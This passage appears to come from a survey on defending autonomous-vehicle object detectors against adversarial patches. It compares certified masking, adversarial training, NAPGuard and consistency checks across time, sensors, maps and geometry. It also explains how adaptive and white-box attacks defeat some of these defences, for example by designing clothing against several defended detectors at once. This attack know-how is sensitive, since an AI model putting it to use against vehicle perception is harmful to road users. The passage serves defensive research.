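*PatchDEMUX* (2025) extends double masking to images with several labels, a step towards detection, but labels don't give the objects' locations. Two certified defences for detectors, DetectorGuard and ObjectSeeker, address hiding attacks. In the benchmark, YOLO v3's average precision under a T-SEA patch was 32.2 without a defence, 68.5 with DetectorGuard, 69.2 with ObjectSeeker and 87.4 with NAPGuard. These scores were measured against a patch made without accounting for the defences, so they don't show how much either certified defence can guarantee. ObjectSeeker also needs a limit on the number of patches, and the computation it needs grows exponentially with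 that number.

### Checks outside the model

The defences above work on one image at a time. A vehicle can also check whether a detection is consistent with earlier frames, other sensors, a map or the geometry of the road.

The most common defence is to check that detections agree over time, which trackers already do. This check stopped most of the early stop-sign attacks in simulated drives, but SysAdv often got past it because it is in effect an adaptive attack on the check. Spatial memorization helps against hiding attacks but not against appearing attacks.

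For systems that combine cameras with radar, Zhou and colleagues recommend estimating each sensor's reliability separately and switching to the other when one fails badly. They base this on how the systems failed, and did not test it in their experiments. An object built to fool both sensors could still defeat this defence.

A map helps with permanent signs but not with pedestrians or temporary roadworks. If the map records a stop sign at a junction, the car can stop there even when a sticker prevents the camera from detecting the sign.

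Geometry can expose some false objects. Suppose a camera 1.5 m above a flat road, with a focal length of 1,200 pixels, detects a "car" whose base is 60 pixels below the horizon. The base must be 1,200 × 1.5 / 60 = 30 m away. If its bounding box is 20 pixels tall, the object is 0.5 m high, which is too low for a car.

A second clue is how the object's image grows as the camera approaches. Between 30 m and 15 m, an upright object doubles in height in the image, while a flat poster 3 m long nearly quadruples, from about 5.5 rows to 20. This difference could distinguish an AdvRoad poster from a vehicle, provided the system measures the visible shape instead of relying on the fooled detector's box. A hiding attack may leave no box to check.

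### How the four compare

| Defence | Attacks covered | Physical evidence | Clean accuracy, before and after | Cost in use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PBCAT | Patches and some clothing | Four videos, no success rates | 96.2 to 95.4 (people) | None |
| NAPGuard | Patches similar to its training examples | Removed ordinary prints but failed against adaptive clothing | 96.2 to 96.1 (people) | One extra network per image |
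| PatchCleanser, retrained for signs | Any single patch up to 2.4% of the image | None | 99.2% to 93.7% (signs) | 36 to 666 classifications per image |
| Checks outside the model | Errors that conflict with other evidence | Real detection rates replayed in simulated drives | Depends on how strict the check is | Usually small |

The accuracy figures come from different tasks, so only the change within each row is meaningful. Nearly all of PBCAT's extra computation is in training, which took 44 hours on eight graphics cards, compared with 34 for training on faint noise alone. A carmaker could therefore combine it with checks over time and between sensors without slowing the detector. Certified masking is better suited to systems that classify one cropped sign and can run the extra passes.

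### Strong against transferred patterns, weak against white-box ones

A defence can stop transferred patterns just by turning the target's gradient in a new direction, because their effect depends on the cosine between the surrogate's gradient and the target's. If the defence lowers the cosine from 0.2 to 0.02, a transferred pattern loses 90% of its effect, but an attacker who can compute the new gradient can still make a pattern as effective as before. To protect against that attacker too, a defence has to make the model less sensitive in every direction the attacker could use.

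Zhang and colleagues observed this kind of gap with FNC, a defence that limits unusually strong features inside the network. The defended detector kept an average precision above 60 against patches designed on the undefended one, even when the researchers enlarged them. But when they designed the patches against the defended detector, larger ones were more effective, and at 1.5 times the usual width the defended detector did no better than an undefended one.

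PBCAT has a smaller gap. Li and colleagues trained three detectors with it and designed patches on each. Average precision was 64 when the same detector was both surrogate and target, and 75 when they differed. A PBCAT-trained Faster R-CNN scored 90.9 against a T-SEA patch designed on an ordinary Faster R-CNN, so that test alone would overstate the defence's robustness.

The result for transferred attacks still matters for cars on sale, because outsiders can't inspect their software. But it holds only while the attacker lacks a good copy of the defended model. Keeping the choice of defence secret may not help much. Zhang and colleagues designed their adversarial clothes against several defended detectors at once, so an attacker who can list the likely defences may not need to know which one a system uses.
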